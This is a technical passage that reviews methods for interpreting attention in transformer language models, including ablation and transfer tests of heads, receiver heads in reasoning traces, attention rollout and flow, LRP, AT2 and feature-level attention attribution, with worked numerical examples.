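Claims about an attention head's role often rest on three findings: removing the head damages a behaviour, its output contains information about the task, and restoring the output repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) also tested whether the output carries the same computation into a different prompt. He used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 25 prompts for each of five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

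The clock-time questions in Qwen show that an attention head's apparent role can seem convincing but be wrong. The evidence might suggest that the leading head, 0-0, helps the model choose which calculation to do. Ablating five selected heads made the correct answer to clock-time questions about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other kinds of question. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of question from the outputs of heads selected this way, with 77% to 91% accuracy. Restoring head 0-0's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions.

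Quirke then took the head's output from a prompt that asks for the time some hours *after* a given time and inserted it into a matching prompt that asks for the time some hours *before*. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which is consistent with the head carrying the instruction to add. But it rose more, by 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same calculation. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers also rose, including impossible ones. The head therefore seems to carry general information about its prompt rather than the instruction to add.

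In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth. In four cases, the inserted output changed the log-probability by 0.02 or less. In one it moved the answer in the wrong direction, and in three the controls moved about as much.

Head 23-12 in Qwen, which had appeared to be an arithmetic head, probably supports the answer after the model has chosen the calculation. Restoring its output at the answer positions repaired all the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired only 2%. The head also isn't specific to arithmetic. On a larger set of questions, ablating it lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on other questions, mostly those about times.

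The heads may still carry an instruction despite these failures, because the instruction in the new prompt could override it. As a check on the method, Quirke inserted a vector already known to represent a task. The vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and most of those results have no confidence intervals.

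Still, a head's output can pass this kind of test. When Wang and colleagues inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences, the model's preference reversed by about the amount they expected. Success was easier because they inserted four heads' outputs together and their sentences contained no explicit instruction to override. But they had also worked out what information the heads were sending and which later heads received it. Quirke picked his heads by ablation and had no comparable account of how they work. A role read off an attention map has even less evidence to support it, because the map doesn't establish any of the first three findings.

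### Attention between written steps

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each new token can draw on all the earlier steps. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested whether attention shows which steps matter. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

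For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Some heads, which they call "receiver heads", concentrated on a few earlier sentences. The heads that did this on half of the problems tended to do it on the other half (the correlation was 0.67), and different receiver heads often concentrated on the same sentences. They gave more attention to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work than to those that carry out a calculation.

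Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's importance without looking inside the model. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, where it had to write a replacement. They compared the results, excluding cases where the replacement meant much the same as the original. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a sentence stating a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely.

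Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. Part of that correlation may come from the sentences' positions in the solution, which Bogdan and colleagues say confound the attention measure. Attention can therefore suggest which sentences to test, but it poorly predicts how much each one matters.

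They next ablated the receiver heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems. For comparison, they ablated the same number of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads ablated, of 1,920 | Accuracy without the receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads made no significant difference. The two groups differed significantly only when more than a quarter of the model's heads were ablated. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but so many heads must also do a great deal besides attending to plans and doubts. As with the masked heads in BERT, the ablation can't show that the heads help because of their attention patterns.

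### Blocking attention to a step

In their most direct test, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head. They kept the rest of the solution as written and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This changes only whether later tokens can attend to the sentence, unlike ablating a head.

The results agreed only weakly with the resampling experiment. The correlation between the two measures was positive for 19 of the 20 solutions and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and also counts effects that pass through other sentences. But squaring the correlations shows that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, or 12% for nearby sentences. Some of the changes may also be a reaction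 to the blocking itself, since the model wasn't trained on text with blocked sentences.

In one example from Bogdan and colleagues, a model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13 it starts to convert the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. (The first 6 is 110 in binary, so it needs only three bits.) The model gives the decimal value, 419,430, in sentence 32, sets out to verify it in sentence 46, and confirms it in sentence 59. Blocking attention to sentence 32 markedly affected sentences 46 and 59, and they interpret these links as part of how the model verifies its work.

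The links show that the model's predictions in those sentences depend on access to sentence 32, but not how the model uses that sentence's contents. If sentence 59 repeats the number, an induction head that copies the digits would produce the same link without any checking. A weak link can also be misleading, because if another sentence restates 419,430, the model can get the number there. Blocking sentence 32 will then have little effect, even though the whole solution depends on that result.

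### Reasoning about gender

Pearman and colleagues also examined what the models wrote before answering multiple-choice questions about gender, for which the correct answer is always "unknown". They put both sides of the comparison in each prompt instead of swapping words between two prompts. For example, one prompt has the answer options "My new male coworker is dominant" and "My new male coworker is submissive". The models answered either directly or after writing up to 200 tokens of reasoning. The table shows how often two of the five models correctly chose "unknown".

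| Set of questions | Llama-3-8B, direct | Llama-3-8B, with reasoning | Mistral-7B, direct | Mistral-7B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 43.2% | 76.1% | 64.5% | 94.8% |
| SocioEconomicQA | 22.1% | 31.3% | 64.7% | 79.5% |
| StereoSet | 32.2% | 40.4% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 45.8% | 48.5% | 69.1% | 83.2% |

Reasoning helped most on BBQ, whose questions the models may have seen in training. Pearman and colleagues found that the models' reasoning about one version of BBQ repeated text from another version word for word. Choosing "unknown" more often did not always make the remaining answers more balanced. On StereoSet, Llama's share of stereotypical answers exceeded its share of anti-stereotypical ones by 15 percentage points without reasoning and by 20 with it.

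The paper reports attention results for three Qwen models on StereoSet, but none for Llama or Mistral. The answer rates for the Qwen models are also less reliable, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. With reasoning, Qwen-7B chose "unknown" on BBQ 97.3% of the time in the main results but 55.1% in the appendix. In both sets, though, Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B chose "unknown" less often on StereoSet after reasoning, even though their attention to the two biased options became more balanced.

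Some of this mismatch may come from how Pearman and colleagues score attention. With $a_{i,s}$ and $a_{i,a}$ for the attention weights from position $i$ to the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words, a head's score is

$$\sum_i (a_{i,s} + a_{i,a}) \ln \frac{a_{i,s}}{a_{i,a}}$$

At one position, weights of 0.04 and 0.01 add 0.069 to the score, but weights of 0.0004 and 0.0001 add only 0.0007, even though the ratio is the same. Equal weights add nothing. A score near zero can therefore mean either that attention is balanced or that there is hardly any. Pearman and colleagues also computed the score after adding the model's answer to the prompt, so it includes attention from the answer, which can't have influenced the model's choice.

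The small networks trained to predict the answer from the residual stream were generally less accurate after reasoning for Qwen-7B and QwQ but more accurate for Qwen-32B. Attention, the residual stream and the answers thus did not change together, and Pearman and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces bias only superficially.

The written steps were no better guide to the answer. Three authors labelled 257 pieces of reasoning by hand, then trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Coherent reasoning was about equally common before biased answers and "unknown" ones. Sometimes the logic was sound but the answer was biased, and sometimes the answer contradicted the reasoning or seemed random. The labels are imperfect, but a model can evidently write a sensible argument and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

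### Reading a step and drawing an inference from it

A large attention weight on an earlier step shows that a head read from that position, but not that the model inferred its next statement from that step. Suppose a model answers a question by writing "17 × 6 = 102" and then "102 + 8 = 110", and just before it writes "110", one head gives the 102 in the first equation a weight of 0.6. The head may be supplying a number for the addition. It may also be helping to copy the format of the previous line, or marking the number as one that has already occurred, as the induction heads did with "John". Meanwhile, the model may get 110 directly from the question.

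Changing the step can distinguish some of these possibilities. An experimenter could replace 102 with 112 in both lines, leave the question unchanged and let the model continue after "112 + 8 =". If it still writes "110", it is getting the answer from somewhere else, probably the question. If it writes "120", its answer depends on the number in the written steps. If it also gives the right sum for many other pairs of numbers, it is adding the numbers in the steps. The head's weight on the first result could be 0.6 in all of these runs.

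## Which methods improve on reading raw attention weights?

A raw attention weight describes one step in one head. Kobayashi and colleagues improved on it by including the vector that the weight multiplies, but their measure covers only one layer at a time. Other methods follow information through all the layers, use ablations to determine which heads' weights to rely on, or explain why a head attended where it did. The computation required ranges from a few matrix multiplications to training extra networks on the model's internal values.

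### Tracing attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention from a late layer back to the input words. The simpler one is attention rollout, which Neely and colleagues later used in their comparison. It averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix, $W$. Because each position also keeps its own content in the residual stream, Abnar and Zuidema mix $W$ in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position attends only to itself:

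$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. Take a two-layer model that reads two tokens and lets each attend to both. Each row below lists the average weights from one token:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing in the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.28 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

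In layer 2, the first token has a weight of 0.6 on the second, so a raw attention map suggests that it draws mostly on the second word. Rollout attributes only 28% to that word, because the first position kept much of its own content and some of what it read from the second position had come from the first word in layer 1.

Their other method, attention flow, treats each entry of $A$ as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from a final position to an input word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From the first token's final position to the second word, the route through the first position carries 0.1 and the route through the second carries 0.3, for a total of 0.4. The total for the first word is 1.0, so flow scores don't have to add up to 1.

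To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the rank correlation, averaged over 2,000 sentences, of the attention scores with this change and with gradients.

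| Attention score | Correlation with replacing the word | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow are much better than the raw weights of the last layer, but for this model the raw weights of the first layer are almost as good as rollout. The advantage over last-layer weights was smaller on another task, classifying film reviews with DistilBERT, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

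Abnar and Zuidema also had BERT choose between "his" and "her" in two sentences. In "The author talked to Sara about ___ book", rollout and flow both favoured the person who matched BERT's choice, while the raw weights of the last layer did not. In "Mary convinced John of ___ love", only flow matched. Two sentences are too few to tell whether flow is better at this. Flow is also slow to compute, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. A text with ten times as many tokens takes about 10,000 times as long. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which combines gradients with the relevance scores described below, left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

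Both methods use only attention weights, so they leave out value vectors and feed-forward blocks and can't distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that counts against it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" to mean only what rollout computes, not how the model's internal vectors change.

Abnar and Zuidema warn that in causal models both methods favour early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Attention sinks make this much worse. Suppose every later position gives the first token an average weight of 0.8. Rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix, so each layer shifts 40% of the remaining attribution to the first token. None of it shifts back, because the first position can attend only to itself. After 12 layers, rollout attributes at most about 0.2% ($0.6^{12}$) to all the other tokens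 together, even if the sink's value vector is near zero. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for how many positions each token can attend to, but that would not remove the effect of a sink.

### Dividing the answer's score among the words

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can include the feed-forward blocks. It starts from the logit of the model's answer and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input words. The share that each neuron or word receives is its relevance. If a neuron with a relevance of 10 adds 6 from one input and −1 from another to reach 5, the basic rule divides the 10 in proportion to those contributions, so the inputs get 12 and −2. Because relevance can be negative, LRP can mark the word "dull" as counting against a positive label.

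*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in each layer should add up to the logit, a property called conservation. It also notes that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks.

Attention is harder to handle than a sum because a head multiplies a weight by a value. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the resulting 2 depends on both factors. One rule could give each factor a relevance of 1, while another could hold the weight fixed and give all 2 to the value. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced rules that pass relevance through both the attention weights and the values. Another version, CP-LRP, does not pass it through the weights.

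Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. It takes about as much computation as one backward pass, the step that produces gradients. Later work has questioned parts of this approach. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines where relevance scores differ from the effect of deleting a word, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that methods of this kind fail to attribute relevance to word position.

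Conservation does not show which rule is right, because a rule that assigned the whole logit to the first token would also keep the total constant. Researchers therefore have to test LRP by changing the input, as they would with attention.

LRP also needs a rule for each type of component, so a new architecture can require new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by passing relevance through the graph of basic operations that the software already records to compute gradients.

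### Learning which heads to rely on

Averaging attention over heads gives a sink head as much influence as a head that supplies the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead give each head its own coefficient and learn the coefficients from ablations. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$, which can be a word or a sentence in the prompt, as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar{a}_h(s)$$

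Here $h$ runs over every head in the model, $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient, and $\bar{a}_h(s)$ is its total attention to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For example, one head might have a coefficient of 2, with attention of 0.30 to source A and 0.05 to source B, and another a coefficient of 0.1, with attention of 0.05 to A and 0.80 to B. Source A then scores 0.605 and source B scores 0.18, whereas simple averaging would rank B well above A.

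To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples. In each run they removed about half of the sources at random by blocking all attention to them, and recorded the probability of the original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources rose and fell with that probability.

One example question is how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was in an American football game. As the model Phi-3.5-mini gives the correct answer, 21 yards, and lists all three distances, head 19-4 attends to "27", "21" and "25" in the report of the game. Heads 6-22 and 25-10 attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

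Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. Four contained documents and questions, and for these they used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The other two contained reasoning problems or opinion questions, and for these they used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons before answering. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. The other removed random groups of sources and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones.

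AT2 consistently outperformed both averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as a method that fits a new model to each example using many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself, and those trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

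This is the strongest evidence so far that attention weights contain usable information about what an output depended on. But the information is in a weighted combination of all the heads, and finding the right combination took about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run, while the ablation method needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. Including the training, this method therefore takes less total computation than ablation after about 2,000 answers.

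Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten prompts. Questions from the HotpotQA dataset come with several passages, of which only two contain the answer. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and running the model again improved its answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question.

A high coefficient shows that a head's attention predicts the effect of removing a source, but not that the head carries the information. Another head might supply the answer while this one reliably attends to the same place. A sum of scores also can't represent redundancy, such as when two sentences both state the answer. AT2 gives each head the same coefficient for every text, so it can't account for a head that does different things in different contexts.

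### Learning from human highlights

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, also trained a model to turn attention weights into word scores, but used human judgments instead of ablations. For each token, the model, ExpNet, takes two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the opening marker to the token and one from the token to the marker. A tiny network learns to predict from these 24 weights whether people would highlight the token as a reason for the label. For two of the three tasks, most of the training highlights came from a language model, although people annotated the test sets.

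Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the highlights in the test set.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |
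| Best of the 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

On the grammar task, choosing words at random beat all 12 existing methods, probably more because of the scoring than the methods themselves. Each method had to mark 15 tokens per text, which would be nearly every token in CoLA's short sentences. ExpNet was not held to a fixed number. When Mihaila instead compared rankings, which don't depend on that number, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on the grammar and hate speech tasks.

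Even a fair comparison would measure only plausibility. Mihaila considers agreement with people a more principled standard than faithfulness tests, because deleting words creates unnatural text. But one of his own results shows that an explanation can match human judgments without being faithful to the model. BERT's classifier reads only the final vector at the opening marker. In the last layer, the weights *from* the other tokens *to* the marker change only the vectors at those other tokens, so they can't affect the prediction. Yet on hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only these weights scored 0.503 for agreement with human highlights, higher than the full version.

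### Why did the head attend there?

Like every method so far, the attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) take the attention weights as given. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks from "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features match something a person would recognise, such as the name "Sally". A graph shows how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

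To make these contributions add up, Ameisen and colleagues hold every attention weight at the value it had in the original run. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions, but not why it moved. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it follows "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts like this, where the missing step makes the graph essentially useless.

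Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supply this step by splitting the attention score before the softmax. They write the residual stream at each of the two positions involved as a sum of features, a constant term and an error term, then multiply out the product:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_f \sum_g a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g + \text{terms with the constant or the error}$$

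The vector $x_i$ is the residual stream at the attending position, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at the attended position. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $a_f(i)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at position $i$, and $v_f$ is the feature's vector. Suppose a feature for "yellow" has an activation of 2 at one position, a feature for "banana" has an activation of 3 at the other, and the head's matrices give the pair a value of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the value for "red" and "banana" is −0.5, that pair subtracts 3 at the same activations. Sorting all the pairs by their contributions shows which features raised or lowered the score.

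Kamath and colleagues applied this to a counterfactual pair of yes-or-no questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attend from the colour word to "banana" when the two match, and other heads do so when they don't. The pair of features for "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the heads that detect a match and lowers it in those that detect a mismatch, while the pair for "red" and "banana" does the reverse. The two prompts could look alike on an attention map averaged over heads, because in both some heads attend from the colour to "banana".

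To test this account, they ran the "yellow" prompt and, only in the input these heads use to form their queries, weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one. The matching heads then attended to "banana" less, the others attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

The method explains attention scores but not the weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other positions. Researchers can look up those scores, but they have to find the important ones by hand. Part of each score may fall in the error term, and some models add information about position that isn't in the residual stream. Its explanations are also easier to test on a group of heads than on one. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues changed between 3% and 10% of the heads they were choosing from, and think they needed so many because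 later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

### One head across many texts

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows where a head attends across a large collection of texts and splits its scores into features. They found that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches what it does in general. For example, one head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year. It attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a limit the researchers noticed only when they tried one year after another.

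In another head, a country's name attends more to cities outside the country than to cities in it, a rule that is almost impossible to see in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each name five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is not. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head had a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian organisation to the position of "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the countries rather than to the word itself. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

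They then tried the other 51 African countries, and the median weight was only 0.27. So most of the drop from 0.87 to 0.08 is specific to "Ivory Coast", and the typical difference between another country and Zambia is much smaller. A researcher who tested only the original pair would have found the right direction but greatly overestimated the effect.

Similarly, a head that researchers have called biased because it responds to "nurse" and "she" in a few templates may do something broader, such as checking whether any two things belong together. HeadVis can help test this, but the published analysis covers only one pair of attending and attended positions at a time, so it would miss behaviour that depends on competition between several words.

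### Methods for a counterfactual pair

Two runs of a model, one on "The nurse said she was tired" and one with "he" in place of "she", are enough to show whether the pronoun changes the output. The methods in the table can help explain the change, but they require very different amounts of compute.

| Method | Cost before the first pair | Cost per sentence | What it can show about a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
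| Rollout | None | One run and one matrix product per layer | A change in average attention across layers |
| Flow | None | One run, plus a calculation that quickly becomes slow for long texts | The same |
| LRP | Rules for each type of component | One run and about one backward pass | Which words raise or lower the score of an answer |
| AT2 | About 64,000 runs | Under half a run once the answer exists | Which words the answer would most depend on if removed |
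| Splitting scores into features | Networks trained to find features in every layer | One run, plus a researcher's time to interpret the features | Which properties changed a head's attention |

Rollout is a poor choice for gender pairs because it averages attention weights across heads, which can hide a change in a single head, and then halves any remaining change by mixing in the identity matrix.

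AT2 predicts the effect of deleting a word, which is different from the effect of changing its gender. Deleting "she" removes the subject of "was tired" as well as the gender. One could train the coefficients on swaps instead, but would then need to test them again.

Relevance scores also need a point of comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this general kind compares the input with something, such as a blank or average input, and that the scores have meaning only relative to such choices. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between six methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

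In a counterfactual pair, each sentence is a natural reference for the other. But comparing them makes word-level scores trivial. Integrated Gradients, for example, would attribute the whole difference in output to the pronoun, since no other word changed. The comparison is informative only inside the model, where it can divide the difference among heads or features. Inserting the attention weights from one run into the other, as Vig and colleagues did, tests the heads directly and needs no training.

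Splitting the scores can go a step further and show why those weights differed. In a causal model, only what differs at the pronoun can change a head's score for "nurse":

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \sum_f \sum_g \big(a_f^{\text{she}} - a_f^{\text{he}}\big)\, a_g^{\text{nurse}}\; v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g + \text{terms with the constant or the error}$$

If the largest terms pair a feature for female pronouns with one for occupations associated with women, the head is responding to the stereotype. If they pair the pronoun feature with a feature for any person, the head would respond to "engineer" in the same way. A researcher could then weaken the relevant feature in that head's query alone, as Kamath and colleagues did with "yellow", and check whether the continuation changes.
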